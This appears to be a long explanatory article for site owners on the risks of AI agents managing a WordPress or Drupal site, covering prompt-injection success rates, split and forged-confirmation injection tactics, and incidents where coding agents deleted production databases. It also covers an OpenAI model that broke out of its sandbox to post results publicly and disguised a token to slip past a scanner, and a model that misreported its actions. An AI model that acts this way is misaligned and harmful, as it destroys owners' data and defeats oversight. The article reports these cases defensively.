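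Caution did not always protect the agents. An agent often looks for confirmation before acting on a suspicious request, and an attacker can plant that confirmation where the agent will look. When one agent declined to open a link because nothing showed it was genuine, the attacker forged an official-looking post that called the link a mirror of the documentation, and the agent opened it. Of the 185 successful attacks against Qwen3.5-Plus, 144 got past a security check that the agent had started itself. An attacker could do something similar on the magazine's site with two comments, one from a reader who says she paid £15 at the gate and another, apparently from the organisers, confirming the new price. Chang and colleagues note that a filter that inspects each text separately may miss an attack split up in this way.

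Under attack by Conartist, the agents still completed between 87% and 92% of the tasks their users had set, so the owner might not notice anything wrong. The attacks cost about ten cents per case.

Some details of the test make these rates a poor guide to an ordinary website. The main comparison left out Anthropic's larger models. Results also varied with the kind of work. GPT-5.4 resisted every attack in the web-browsing cases but failed in 54% of the database cases. Most importantly, the success rate fell to about 3% when Rong and colleagues gave agents tasks the attacker had not prepared for and withheld all feedback from the attacker. The magazine's agent does the same job every morning, so a commenter can easily guess its task but cannot read its refusals. The rate for that commenter probably lies between 3% and the figures in the table.

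Rong and colleagues also ran 24 cases in which agents used a copy of Reddit through a graphical interface. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had extra protection there because Anthropic's service screened each new screenshot and refused to continue if it found a suspected injection. Conartist still succeeded in 16.7% of cases. The screening also stopped a lot of legitimate work, and when the attacks were crude, the agent completed none of its tasks. A troll who cannot take control of a site's moderation agent may therefore still be able to stop it by putting one obvious injection in the moderation queue.

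These rates are hard to compare. Chang and colleagues sorted injections along nine dimensions, including whether the source counts as trusted, whether the text is visible to a person, whether it relates to the user's topic, and whether it tries to change the agent's memory. Most of the nine benchmarks they examined covered only a small part of this range. Even with all nine combined, 13% of the possible pairings of attack properties never appeared. When the researchers generated variants of 40 AgentDojo cases to fill such gaps, they found successful attacks that the original cases had missed. A model can therefore have an attack success rate near zero without having been tested on, for example, an injection in a draft by a Contributor whom the system treats as trusted.

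Test results are also harder to trust when models suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2, released in November, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. If a model is more careful when a situation looks like a test, its laboratory scores will overstate how well it resists injected instructions on a live site.

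### Repeated attempts

A comment form accepts a new attempt every day. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts, and about a 97% chance in 360 attempts, or roughly one a day for a year. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance, the figure for 360 attempts is about 30%. Cutting the success rate by a factor of ten is well worth doing, but a persistent attacker still poses a substantial risk to the owner over a year.

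This formula takes the success rate of a single attempt, but Gray Swan's 2.0% for Opus 5 is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. If those attempts were independent, each would have succeeded about 0.13% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 360 attempts would be about 38%.

However, attempts are not really independent. A model that ignored a comment yesterday will probably ignore the same comment today, and some set-ups are much easier to attack than others. Suppose half of all agents fall for a certain kind of comment 2% of the time and the other half never do. After 360 attempts on each agent, about 50% of agents will have failed, because nearly all the vulnerable ones will have. The formula would predict 97%, because it uses the average success rate of 1% for every agent.

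This kind of dependence makes the formula overstate the risk. Against Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would be practically certain to succeed, but the measured figure was 78.6%.

An attacker who learns from failure has the opposite effect, because later attempts are better than earlier ones. Both effects seem to be present in Conartist's results against Qwen3.5-Plus. The first attempt succeeded in 15.6% of cases. The second succeeded in about 8% of the remaining cases, presumably because the easy ones had gone. The third succeeded in about 12.5% of the cases still left, as one would expect if the program was learning. Together, the three attempts succeeded in 32.1% of cases, compared with the 40% that the formula predicts.

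Attack outcomes are also dependent across sites. Many sites run the same model with the same plugin, so a comment that works on one will probably work on others. Each owner's risk may be lower than the formula suggests, but a successful attack could work on hundreds of sites in the same week.

### Can the flaw be removed from the model?

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection probably cannot be stopped the way SQL injection was. Programmers ended SQL injection, an attack on databases, by sending commands and data separately. The centre published the paper in December 2025.

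A language model has no boundary between instructions and data, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far in the same way, no matter who wrote that text. Training, marking and detection are all attempts to add this boundary. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but here they can only make the confusion rarer and limit the damage. He advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker who is still refining the injected text is likely to cause some.

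The best reply is that this account of how models work is correct but doesn't settle the practical question. A system without a guaranteed boundary can still fail so rarely that other risks matter more to its owner. Human moderators have no such boundary either, and people fool them too. On this view, the figures for Opus 5 matter more than the theory. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that the success rate of injections drops to "~0" when the company combines the model's training with injection probes and Auto Mode, a feature of its coding agent.

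This reply has become much stronger since 2025. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser against an adaptive attacker, which most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had never faced before publication. But the evidence does not yet justify calling the problem "solved". No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, but even if those were a random sample of real ones, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and Cherny's remark concerns a coding agent. Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defence does not prove that nobody will. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, despite its commercial interest in saying otherwise.

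The National Cyber Security Centre is right that nobody can currently guarantee a model will resist injected instructions, and Anthropic has good evidence that models can resist them much more often. A site owner's choice of model therefore affects how often injections succeed, but she still has to decide how much damage a successful one could do. An injection success rate well below 1% may be acceptable for an agent that can only approve comments, because a successful injection would put one bad comment on a page. That rate is a poor basis for letting the agent change prices or delete posts with no other check.

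## When an agent breaks its instructions without an attacker

The magazine's agent could ignore every injection and still break its owner's rule about prices. For example, it changed the ticket price because of an honest reader's remark, which was not an injection.

Three well-documented failures of this kind happened in databases and hosting accounts, not in a CMS. Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* mentions a "$57K CMS deletion incident" that happened to someone else but gives no details. The database cases still matter to site owners because WordPress keeps its posts in a database, and a coding agent with the hosting account's credentials can delete it just as these agents did. An agent limited to CMS tools would do less damage, but it could break a rule for the same reasons.

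### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a platform where people build apps by telling an agent what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying it out and posting about his progress. Most of what is known about the case comes from those posts and his screenshots of the agent's replies.

Lemkin spent nine days working with the agent on an app for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog post that reproduces a Fast Company article. He then told the agent to freeze the code, meaning it should change nothing. When he returned to the project, the agent had erased the database. Fortune reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

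The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier state, would not work. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide said a rollback also reversed database changes. Gizmodo credits Lemkin with recovering the data, while the Fast Company article credits Replit.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production (live) database, and wrote that this should never be possible. NDTV reports that the company then began separating the development and production databases and building a mode in which the agent can only chat and plan. These changes suggest that the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and that the agent could still write to the live database after reading it.

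### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free data engineering courses. He lost a production database while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, databases and other hosting resources. He described the loss in his newsletter, alexeyondata (*How I Dropped Our Production Database*), and in an interview with Rootly (*Hey Claude, where's my database?*). Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. If that file is missing, Terraform acts as if none of them exist yet.

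By Grigorev's account, events went as follows:

1. He wanted to put a second website on the same hosting setup as the course platform. Claude Code advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. At about 10 pm on 26 February, he started work on a new laptop. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. The agent was running in a mode that skips permission prompts, and it had already created some of them when he stopped it.
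3. He told the agent to delete only the new duplicates, to leave production alone, and to show him the list first.
4. While the agent was deleting, he copied the old state file to the new laptop in an archive and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder. This replaced the current state file with the one that listed the live course platform, and Grigorev did not notice.
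5. The agent proposed to finish the job with "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the state file. He thought this made sense and let it go ahead.
6. The command deleted the live database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic snapshots. Amazon, the hosting provider, found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

The agent's last command broke the rule about production, but disobedience was only a small part of the cause. Grigorev had agreed to the command, and with the earlier state file it would have deleted only duplicates. He calls the incident his own fault and told Rootly that he does not blame Claude.

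He may be a little too generous. He had asked to see a list before anything was deleted, and Terraform normally prints one and waits for a "yes" before it destroys anything. His timeline describes the command that destroyed the database as "auto-approve", an option that skips this step. If the agent chose that option itself, it ignored his request to see the list first, which could have saved the database.

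### PocketOS, April 2026

Crane's company, PocketOS, makes booking software for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, he was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. He says the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an API token, which is a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, in a call that took nine seconds. The volume held the live database and its backups.

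Railway's account supports the parts the company could check. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account, and that Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and says nothing warned him that it could do more. Railway concedes that its steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which level of access to choose.

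Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The details of the agent's task, its rules and its explanation all come from Crane's account.

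### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

The agents' written admissions became the best-known part of the Replit and PocketOS incidents. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" when it found what looked like an empty database. The Cursor agent at PocketOS wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had violated every principle it was given.

Such admissions are weak evidence of why the agent acted. When an owner asks for a reason, the client adds the question to the text of the session and runs the model again. The model has at best limited access to the calculations that led to the earlier tool call, so it mostly has to infer a reason from the transcript, as an outsider would. If the transcript contains a strict rule, a deletion and an angry message from the owner, the model is likely to produce an apology that lists the broken rules, whatever caused the deletion.

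The wording of the question matters too. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed, but Lemkin's question already contained most of the answer. The agent was also wrong about the rollback, so its owner needed to check even its factual statements.

A confession can be useful evidence of what was in the model's context. Cursor's agent quoted one of its rules at length, and Crane says the quotation is consistent with Cursor's published instructions, so the rule was probably in context when the model answered. The quotation doesn't establish that the rule was in context at the time of the deletion, because the client might have supplied it again afterward.

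Text that a model writes before or while it acts is better evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised an access token and wrote in its reasoning at the time that it was doing so to get past the scanner. A log of tool calls can be even better evidence. In Grigorev's case, the replaced state file explains the deletion without relying on the agent's own account.

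### Rules that fade in a long session

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches that limit, many clients replace the older part with a summary, and a rule that the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model. Even a rule that stays in the text can have less effect as more text accumulates after it.

OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. When it trained a model specifically to remember them, the model followed them for longer. This is good evidence that long runs cause some failures, since OpenAI was reporting a weakness in its own product, but OpenAI did not publish failure rates.

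The evidence about summaries is more anecdotal. A commenter on Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* described suffering a similar loss. The commenter now keeps a 25-line file of commands that Claude must never run, and reloads it after every summary.

The magazine's price rule is fairly safe from this problem because the client supplies the standing instructions again each morning. A rule that the owner adds during a session is more easily lost. Suppose she asks the agent to tidy 300 old posts and, after the twentieth, tells it to leave sponsored posts alone. By the two-hundredth post, the agent's context may include that instruction only as a phrase in a summary, or not at all.

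### Rules that block the task

Developers train agents to complete tasks, and sometimes an agent can only complete a task by breaking a rule. OpenAI saw this in an internal model built to work alone for long periods. It was testing the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model's instructions were to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

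The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted its result publicly. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

No one attacked this model, because the contest's organisers had written their instructions for ordinary participants. But the model prioritised a document it had read over the rule it had been given. Prompt injections succeed in the same way, so training a model to rank instructions by source should help with both problems. The magazine's agent could make the same mistake if the owner told it to leave posts as drafts but an editorial handbook on the site contained an instruction to publish every post after proofreading.

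Agents also get past warnings meant to stop them. Prisma, a maker of database software, explains that when a warning halts an automated run, the error message often names the option that overrides it. An agent trying to complete the command will then use that option. Grigorev told Rootly about a post he had seen in which an agent blocked from running a deletion command wrote a short program that did the same thing. That story is third-hand, but OpenAI's account of the scanner describes much the same behaviour.

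### Live systems mistaken for test copies

All three database cases involved some confusion between a live system and something safe to change. Replit's agent was working in development when it deleted live data. According to its own confession, Cursor's agent had assumed its deletion would affect only the staging environment. Grigorev's state file changed mid-job from a list of duplicates to a list of live resources. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the mistake confused the automation about what was "real" and what was safe to delete.

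Prisma describes a simpler case, in which a request to change one field led to the loss of 87 database tables. The project's configuration file pointed at the production database, and the software did not check for this.

Abdelwahab argues that people know the difference between "production" and "staging" even when the software treats them alike, but that an agent often does not. He works for Railway, so he has a reason to emphasise the agent's part in the failure. Still, an agent has to work out which system it is using from names, addresses and settings, which can be missing or wrong.

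The same confusion could easily happen on WordPress. Many hosts let an owner make a staging copy of her site, with the same posts, menus and theme. The only visible difference may be one word in the web address. If the magazine's agent is connected to both sites and is told to "try a new layout on the test site", it could save the layout to the live site instead, and the call would be valid on either one.

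### Credentials the agent was not meant to use

At PocketOS, the agent's mistaken guess could do no harm until the agent found the token. Crane had not given it the token for the task, but the token was in a file on a machine the agent could search, and Railway's API accepted it no matter who used it. OpenAI saw a milder version of this problem in its internal model. When a resource the model had been using disappeared, the model began exploring its user's other machines. It also tried to get into other employees' machines, but failed.

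WordPress stores its database password in plain text in a configuration file on the server. A coding agent that can read the site's files can therefore read the password and use it to change posts, bypassing the CMS's role permissions. An agent that works only through MCP tools will not normally see that file.

### Rules with more than one reading

In its confession, Cursor's agent quoted a rule that banned destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, but the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, so the rule did not literally cover the deletion. Almost any human colleague would still have understood that it applied. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes the rule as a ban on destructive commands in general, which makes the disobedience look clearer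 than it was.

The magazine's rule about prices has similar gaps. The owner probably had ticket prices in mind, but the rule could also apply to an obvious misprint, a price inside a quotation, or an expired discount. An agent that corrects "£150" to "£15" may have broken the rule or done the job she gave it, depending on what she meant by the rule.

Clear instructions help, but an agent may still break them. Crane reports that in December 2025 a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. According to Crane, a member of Cursor's team blamed a critical bug in Plan Mode, the setting that is supposed to keep the agent from making changes. An agent's acknowledgment of a rule is therefore weak evidence that it will follow the rule.

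### How often agents break rules

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how common these failures are, which anecdotes cannot show. The benchmark gave browser agents 375 tasks in three web applications, one of which was the administration site of an online shop. That site is close to a CMS, since staff use it to manage what the shop sells. The tasks came with 3,057 rules, about eight per task on average. Typical rules required the agent to ask before deleting a record, to stay out of certain pages, or not to invent missing information.

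Most earlier tests of web agents counted only whether the agent completed the task. Levy and colleagues added a measure called completion under policy (CuP), which gives credit only if the agent completes the task and breaks none of its rules:

CuP = (tasks completed with no rule broken) ÷ (all tasks).

The three agents tested completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule (the CuP score), so they broke at least one rule in about 38% of the tasks they completed. CuP was 18.2% for tasks with a single rule and 7.1% for tasks with five or more. If those tasks were otherwise equally difficult, each additional rule up to five would have reduced CuP by about a fifth. Tasks with more rules may also have been harder in other ways, so this probably overstates the effect of the rules. The drop is still a reason to be careful about giving an agent a full page of rules.

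These agents are old, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Some of the rules also tested resistance to planted instructions, so attackers account for part of the gap. But CuP leaves out violations in tasks the agent fails to complete. A site owner would also care about those, because an agent might delete a page before giving up. The researchers used a separate measure, the risk ratio, to count violations across all tasks.

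More recent evidence comes mostly from incident counts and from the companies that make the models. Chandler reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. The count includes many cases other than broken rules, and nobody can turn it into a rate without knowing how many agents were running then.

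After the GitHub incident and others like it, OpenAI paused internal use of its long-running model. It retrained the model and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model started a second coding agent with its permission checks turned off, although the job did not require it. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed.

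Two months later, OpenAI had the same kind of trouble with a model it had intended to sell. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. In internal tests it had gone ahead with tasks without asking permission, and had sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI calls this a problem of "scope authorization".

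Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Newer models have become much better at resisting injections, but Astra was worse than its predecessor at staying within its instructions. An owner who upgrades her agent's model therefore cannot assume that it will follow her rules more reliably.

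Astra also did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. This would be a serious fault in the magazine's agent, because the owner relies on its morning summary to learn what has changed on her site. If the agent changed a price and left that out of the summary, she might first hear of it from a reader.

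## What a wrong change does and how much can be undone

The harm from a wrong change depends on how long it goes unnoticed as well as on whether the CMS can reverse it. If an agent changes a ticket price from £12 to £15, the wrong price may be public for days before a reader writes in about it. The owner can restore the £12 price in a minute because WordPress has kept the earlier text, but she can't do much for the people who saw £15 and made other plans.

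### From an approved comment to a new plugin

The table runs roughly from mild to severe. For deletions it follows the *WordPress.com MCP tools reference*, the host's documentation for its agent tools.

| Operation | Immediate effect | What WordPress can restore | What the owner may not get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a comment | The comment appears under the post | She can unapprove or trash it | Emails to people following the discussion |
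| Edit a published post or page | Visitors get the new text | The old title, text and excerpt, from revisions | Readers' decisions, and copies in feeds and search results |
| Publish a draft | The post becomes public | She can turn it back into a draft | Newsletter emails and social media posts |
| Delete a post, page or comment | It disappears from the site | All of it, from the trash, for 30 days | Visitors who met an error page |
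| Delete a category or tag | Its archive page disappears | Nothing | The record of which posts belonged to it |
| Change or delete a menu | Every page showing the menu changes | Usually nothing | Visitors who followed a wrong link |
| Change a setting, such as the home page | The whole site may change | Nothing, so she must know the old value | Search traffic, if the setting hides the site |
| Create a user or raise a user's role | Somebody gains access | She can delete the account or lower the role | Whatever that person read or copied |
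| Install and activate a plugin | New code runs on the server | She can remove the plugin, but not undo what it did | Data and passwords the plugin sent elsewhere |

The magazine's agent has an Editor account, so it can do everything down to deleting categories and tags. Changing menus, settings, users or plugins normally requires an Administrator account.

A deleted page is often easier to put right than a changed price, even though deletion looks worse. Somebody soon notices that the page is missing, and an editor can restore all of it from the trash. A wrong price can go unnoticed because it looks like any other price. If 50 people a day read the post about the fair and nobody complains for six days, 300 people will have seen the wrong figure.

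The 30-day rule also depends on which tool the agent uses. On WordPress VIP, bethurban notes, agents cannot delete a post permanently. Sim, another product that connects agents to WordPress.com, documents a delete tool with an option to bypass the trash. Glama's *WordPress MCP Server* describes a third-party server with a similar option. WordPress.com moves deleted pictures to the trash, but a self-hosted site with default settings has no trash for media, so deleting a picture there is permanent. In both cases, posts that used the picture may show a gap.

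Deleting a category doesn't delete its posts. WordPress.com moves them to "Uncategorized" and turns any subcategories into top-level ones. If the magazine has filed 400 posts under "What's On", the owner can recreate the category in seconds, but WordPress.com no longer has a record of which posts were in it. She would have to sort them by hand or consult a backup.

Some small edits change many pages. A synced pattern is a block of content that WordPress reuses on many pages, such as a box with the magazine's phone number. According to bethurban's list, an edit to it appears everywhere the site uses it. Edits to header and footer templates also affect many pages but are easier to undo. When an agent first changes one of these templates, WordPress saves a customised copy that overrides the theme's version, so removing the copy restores the original.

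Changes to user accounts are more serious because an attacker who gets an agent to create an Administrator account can still log in after the owner has disconnected the agent. Scalekit's listing of WordPress.com's tools includes inviting users, changing their roles and removing them. An invitation sends a real email, and the listing marks removal as irreversible.

A plugin can do even more harm because its code can read and change nearly everything WordPress can. According to the same listing, an agent can install, activate and uninstall plugins. Uninstalling a legitimate plugin can also destroy data, which is presumably why WordPress.com's tool first returns a preview of the affected data.

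Some of the tools can change settings outside the CMS. According to Scalekit, an agent can change a domain's DNS records, which browsers and mail servers use to find the site and deliver its email. A wrong record could send visitors to another server or stop the magazine's mail. WordPress.com has a tool that restores its default web records, but the defaults don't include the owner's mail settings. Other networks may also keep using the wrong record until their stored copies expire.

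### What revisions keep

The tools reference describes updates as only "Partially" reversible, with "previous values lost". This understates how reversible an agent's most common edit is, but it is about right for the other edits.

WordPress saves a revision when somebody changes a post's title, main text or excerpt, as WP Kama's *Post Revisions (changes)* explains. The old ticket price was in the main text, so it survives. PublishPress' *What Post Details Are Stored in WordPress Revisions?* lists what revisions leave out: the post's web address, categories, tags, featured image and discussion settings. PublishPress sells publishing plugins, so it has a commercial interest in pointing out what revisions miss, but WP Kama agrees that they cover the title, main text and excerpt.

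An agent can therefore make changes that leave no revision. On WordPress.com, it can set a field to request that search engines leave a post out of their results. The post would look the same to the site's owner and readers, and the only symptom would be a slow fall in visitors.

WordPress doesn't keep revisions of comments either. WordPress.com's tools let an agent change a comment's text and the name attached to it, so a wrong update could attribute to a reader something they never wrote. WordPress also keeps no revisions of picture captions or the names of categories and tags.

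Even for the main text, the revisions available depend on the site's settings. WordPress keeps every revision by default, but an owner can set a limit to save space, and WordPress then deletes the oldest. With a limit of three, three separate wrong edits can remove the last correct version. Some sites keep revisions for only some types of content. The UNC School of Medicine tells its staff that revision history exists for pages but not for posts, events or profiles.

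The school also warns that restoring a revision replaces the whole page. Suppose the agent changes the ticket price on Monday and a colleague corrects the date of the fair on Tuesday. If the owner restores Sunday's version on Wednesday, she fixes the price but also undoes her colleague's correction. Comparing the versions and retyping the price would be safer.

Restoring posts by hand is also much slower than an agent's edits. WordPress.com's instructions, *Restore a revision of a page or post*, have the user open one post, move a slider to the right version and click a button. At two minutes a post, restoring 300 damaged posts would take ten hours. *StifLi Flex MCP*, a plugin that gives agents 116 tools on self-hosted sites, advertises an undo function, which could save a lot of time after accidental damage. It is a poor substitute for a backup, though, if the agent's account can also delete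 the plugin or its records.

### Copies that have left the site

WordPress can restore only the content it stores, but publishing a post also sends copies elsewhere. The tools reference lists newsletter and social media options among a post's fields. If an agent publishes an unfinished draft on a site that emails new posts to subscribers, the owner can unpublish it at once but can't recall the emails. She can only send a correction, which some subscribers won't open.

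Feeds cause a similar problem. A feed is a machine-readable list of a site's latest posts, which news-reading apps fetch at intervals. If an app fetched the post while the price was wrong, it may keep that copy and never replace it.

Search engines hold copies as well, and a search result can show the old text until the engine visits the page again. Many hosts also use a cache, which stores ready-made pages for quick delivery. It can briefly protect readers from a wrong edit by serving the earlier page, but it can also keep serving the wrong price after the owner has fixed it. After restoring a page, she should clear the cache and check the page in a browser where she isn't logged in.

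On WordPress VIP, an agent can mark a batch of form entries as spam, and bethurban notes that these updates also train Akismet, an outside spam filter. If the agent is wrong, the owner can restore the entries, but Akismet will already have received the bad examples. Restoring the entries through the same tool should send Akismet the opposite examples.

Restoring a page doesn't help readers who have already acted on the wrong version. If a family decided not to go to the fair because of the wrong figure, the organisers lost the sale. If an agent had replaced the bank details on a donation page, restoring the page would not return the money people had already sent.

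### When model output runs as code

An agent without write access can still do serious damage if the software around it handles its output carelessly. A browser displays some of the text in a web page and runs some of it as script. Website software normally removes script from what strangers write before it reaches the browser, but several Drupal modules failed to apply the same filter to text written by a model.

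Drupal's advisory *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2025, SA-CONTRIB-2025-119) concerns a module that lets users chat with an agent. The module didn't sufficiently filter the model's answers, so an injection in user-generated content could end up as script in the chat user's browser. The developers fixed this in versions 1.0.7, 1.1.7 and 1.2.4.

The AI SEO/GEO Analyzer module had a similar fault, which Drupal (2026) disclosed on 8 July. The module sends a page and its comments to a model and asks for a report on how well search engines will handle the page. It then converted the answer to HTML and stored it without applying Drupal's usual filters, which led to stored XSS in a report meant for privileged users. Version 1.1.3 fixed the fault. The DropTimes' *Drupal Advisories Flag Unsupported Projects, SQL Injection, and AI-Generated HTML* reports that 3,012 sites use the module.

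The analyzer was only meant to write a report. But a script running in an administrator's browser can act with her login, so a stranger's comment could in principle lead to a new user or a changed page. The site would record those changes under the administrator's name, so an owner who searched only for changes by an agent's account would miss them.

Drupal notes that prompt injection is unpredictable and any attempt may fail. That gives some protection, but a planted comment stays on the page and could work the next time somebody runs a report. Drupal rated exploitation of both flaws as theoretical, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-15085* (2026) had no record of anyone exploiting the analyzer's flaw as of 22 November.

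The fix for both is to treat model output as untrusted and filter it before it reaches a browser. Developers have to do this everywhere the software displays model output, and they can easily miss a place. Drupal's *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026) reports that the main AI module had the same kind of flaw again in June, this time when users previewed model-generated text.

An earlier flaw was more dangerous because the output reached the server's command line, or shell. In March 2025, Drupal disclosed that AI Automators, an optional part of the AI module that uses a model to fill in a site's fields, placed unsanitised input in shell commands. The DropTimes' *Security Advisory* explains that, for video, it put timestamps from the model and the names of uploaded files into a command to a video program. A shell gives special meaning to certain characters, so a timestamp or file name containing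 them could run as a separate command. An attacker who controlled that text could run any command on the server, which is more than a WordPress or Drupal administrator can usually do.

Version 1.0.5 fixed the flaw. The DropTimes recommends escapeshellarg(), a PHP function that quotes a value so that the shell treats it as data. It is even safer to start the video program without a shell and to reject any timestamp that contains anything other than digits and punctuation. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-31692 in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). The DropTimes gives the number as CVE-2025-3169, which belongs to an unrelated flaw in the program Projeqtor.

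On a self-hosted WordPress site with default settings, Editors can save script in a post, just as Administrators can. The magazine's agent could therefore store script even if no plugin had a flaw. WordPress.com strips some markup when an agent saves a post and lists what it removed in the tool's result.

### Planted text that stays and spreads

Correcting the ticket price leaves the comment that caused the change in place. The magazine's agent may read the comment again, and if the agent also approved it for publication, the site's chatbot and visitors' own agents may read it too.

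WordPress.com has a tool that lets a reader's agent search a public blog if the blog's owner has opted in, according to Scalekit's listing. The tool returns matching text and the blog's guidelines, along with an instruction to answer in the author's voice. If a post contained an injection, the agent would receive it as text from a site its user had chosen to trust.

Planted text could spread if it also got each agent to publish a copy. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated the principle in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), using email assistants they built in a laboratory. They sent one assistant a message containing an injection. Its model repeated the injection in its reply, so the assistant that received the reply read it too. The researchers used this to send spam and extract personal data, but did not release it on real mailboxes.

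Email suits this kind of spreading because every reply goes straight to another reader. A web page has to wait for an agent to visit, and the agent must be able to write somewhere else. Suppose n such agents read each copy before anybody removes it, and a fraction s of them publish a new copy. Each copy then produces on average

R = n × s

new ones, and the text spreads only if R is greater than 1. If 1% of agents obey, more than 100 agents with write access have to read each copy. A comment on a small town's magazine will hardly get that many. A tool description or a popular plugin's documentation might, because thousands of agents could read the same text.

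The improvement in models since 2025 therefore does more to limit spreading than to prevent single attacks. A drop in s from 10% to 1% still leaves a patient attacker with a fair chance against one site, but it can turn a growing outbreak into one that dies out. An attacker could offset part of that drop by planting the text where the same agents read it every day.

There is little evidence of self-spreading text on real websites. Such text would have to succeed against one CMS agent after another, and the reports of Google's and Forcepoint's searches don't confirm that it succeeded against even one. Forcepoint found repeated templates, but people copying one another would explain those just as well. Both searches could still have missed text that spread on a small scale among drafts and comments held for moderation.

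### Recovering the magazine's site

Suppose a reader emails the owner on Thursday about the wrong price. She doesn't yet know whether somebody planted text to manipulate the agent or the agent broke its rule on its own, and the order of her next steps matters.

1. **Revoke the agent's access.** She deletes its application password, or disconnects the client if the site is on WordPress.com. Closing the chat window isn't enough, because a scheduled session could still log in. She also deletes any other application passwords on the agent's account and checks the list of users for strangers. It would be a mistake to ask the agent to repair the damage, since it might read the planted comment again.
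2. **Preserve the records.** Nicastro, in *WordPress.com Enables AI Agents to Write & Manage Content*, reports that the host's Activity Log includes everything agents do. Self-hosted WordPress has no complete log of this kind unless the owner or her host has added one. She copies whatever exists to her own computer, along with the server's logs and the client's record of the session. If a plugin keeps its log in the site's database, restoring an old copy of the database would erase it.
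3. **Find every change the agent made.** The price is only the change somebody noticed. The client's record should show what the model read before it edited the post, and so when the trouble began. From that point on, she checks every revision saved by the agent's account. WordPress itself doesn't record who approved a comment, so without a separate log she has to look at all the recent ones. If the agent had been using her own account, its edits would be mixed with hers.
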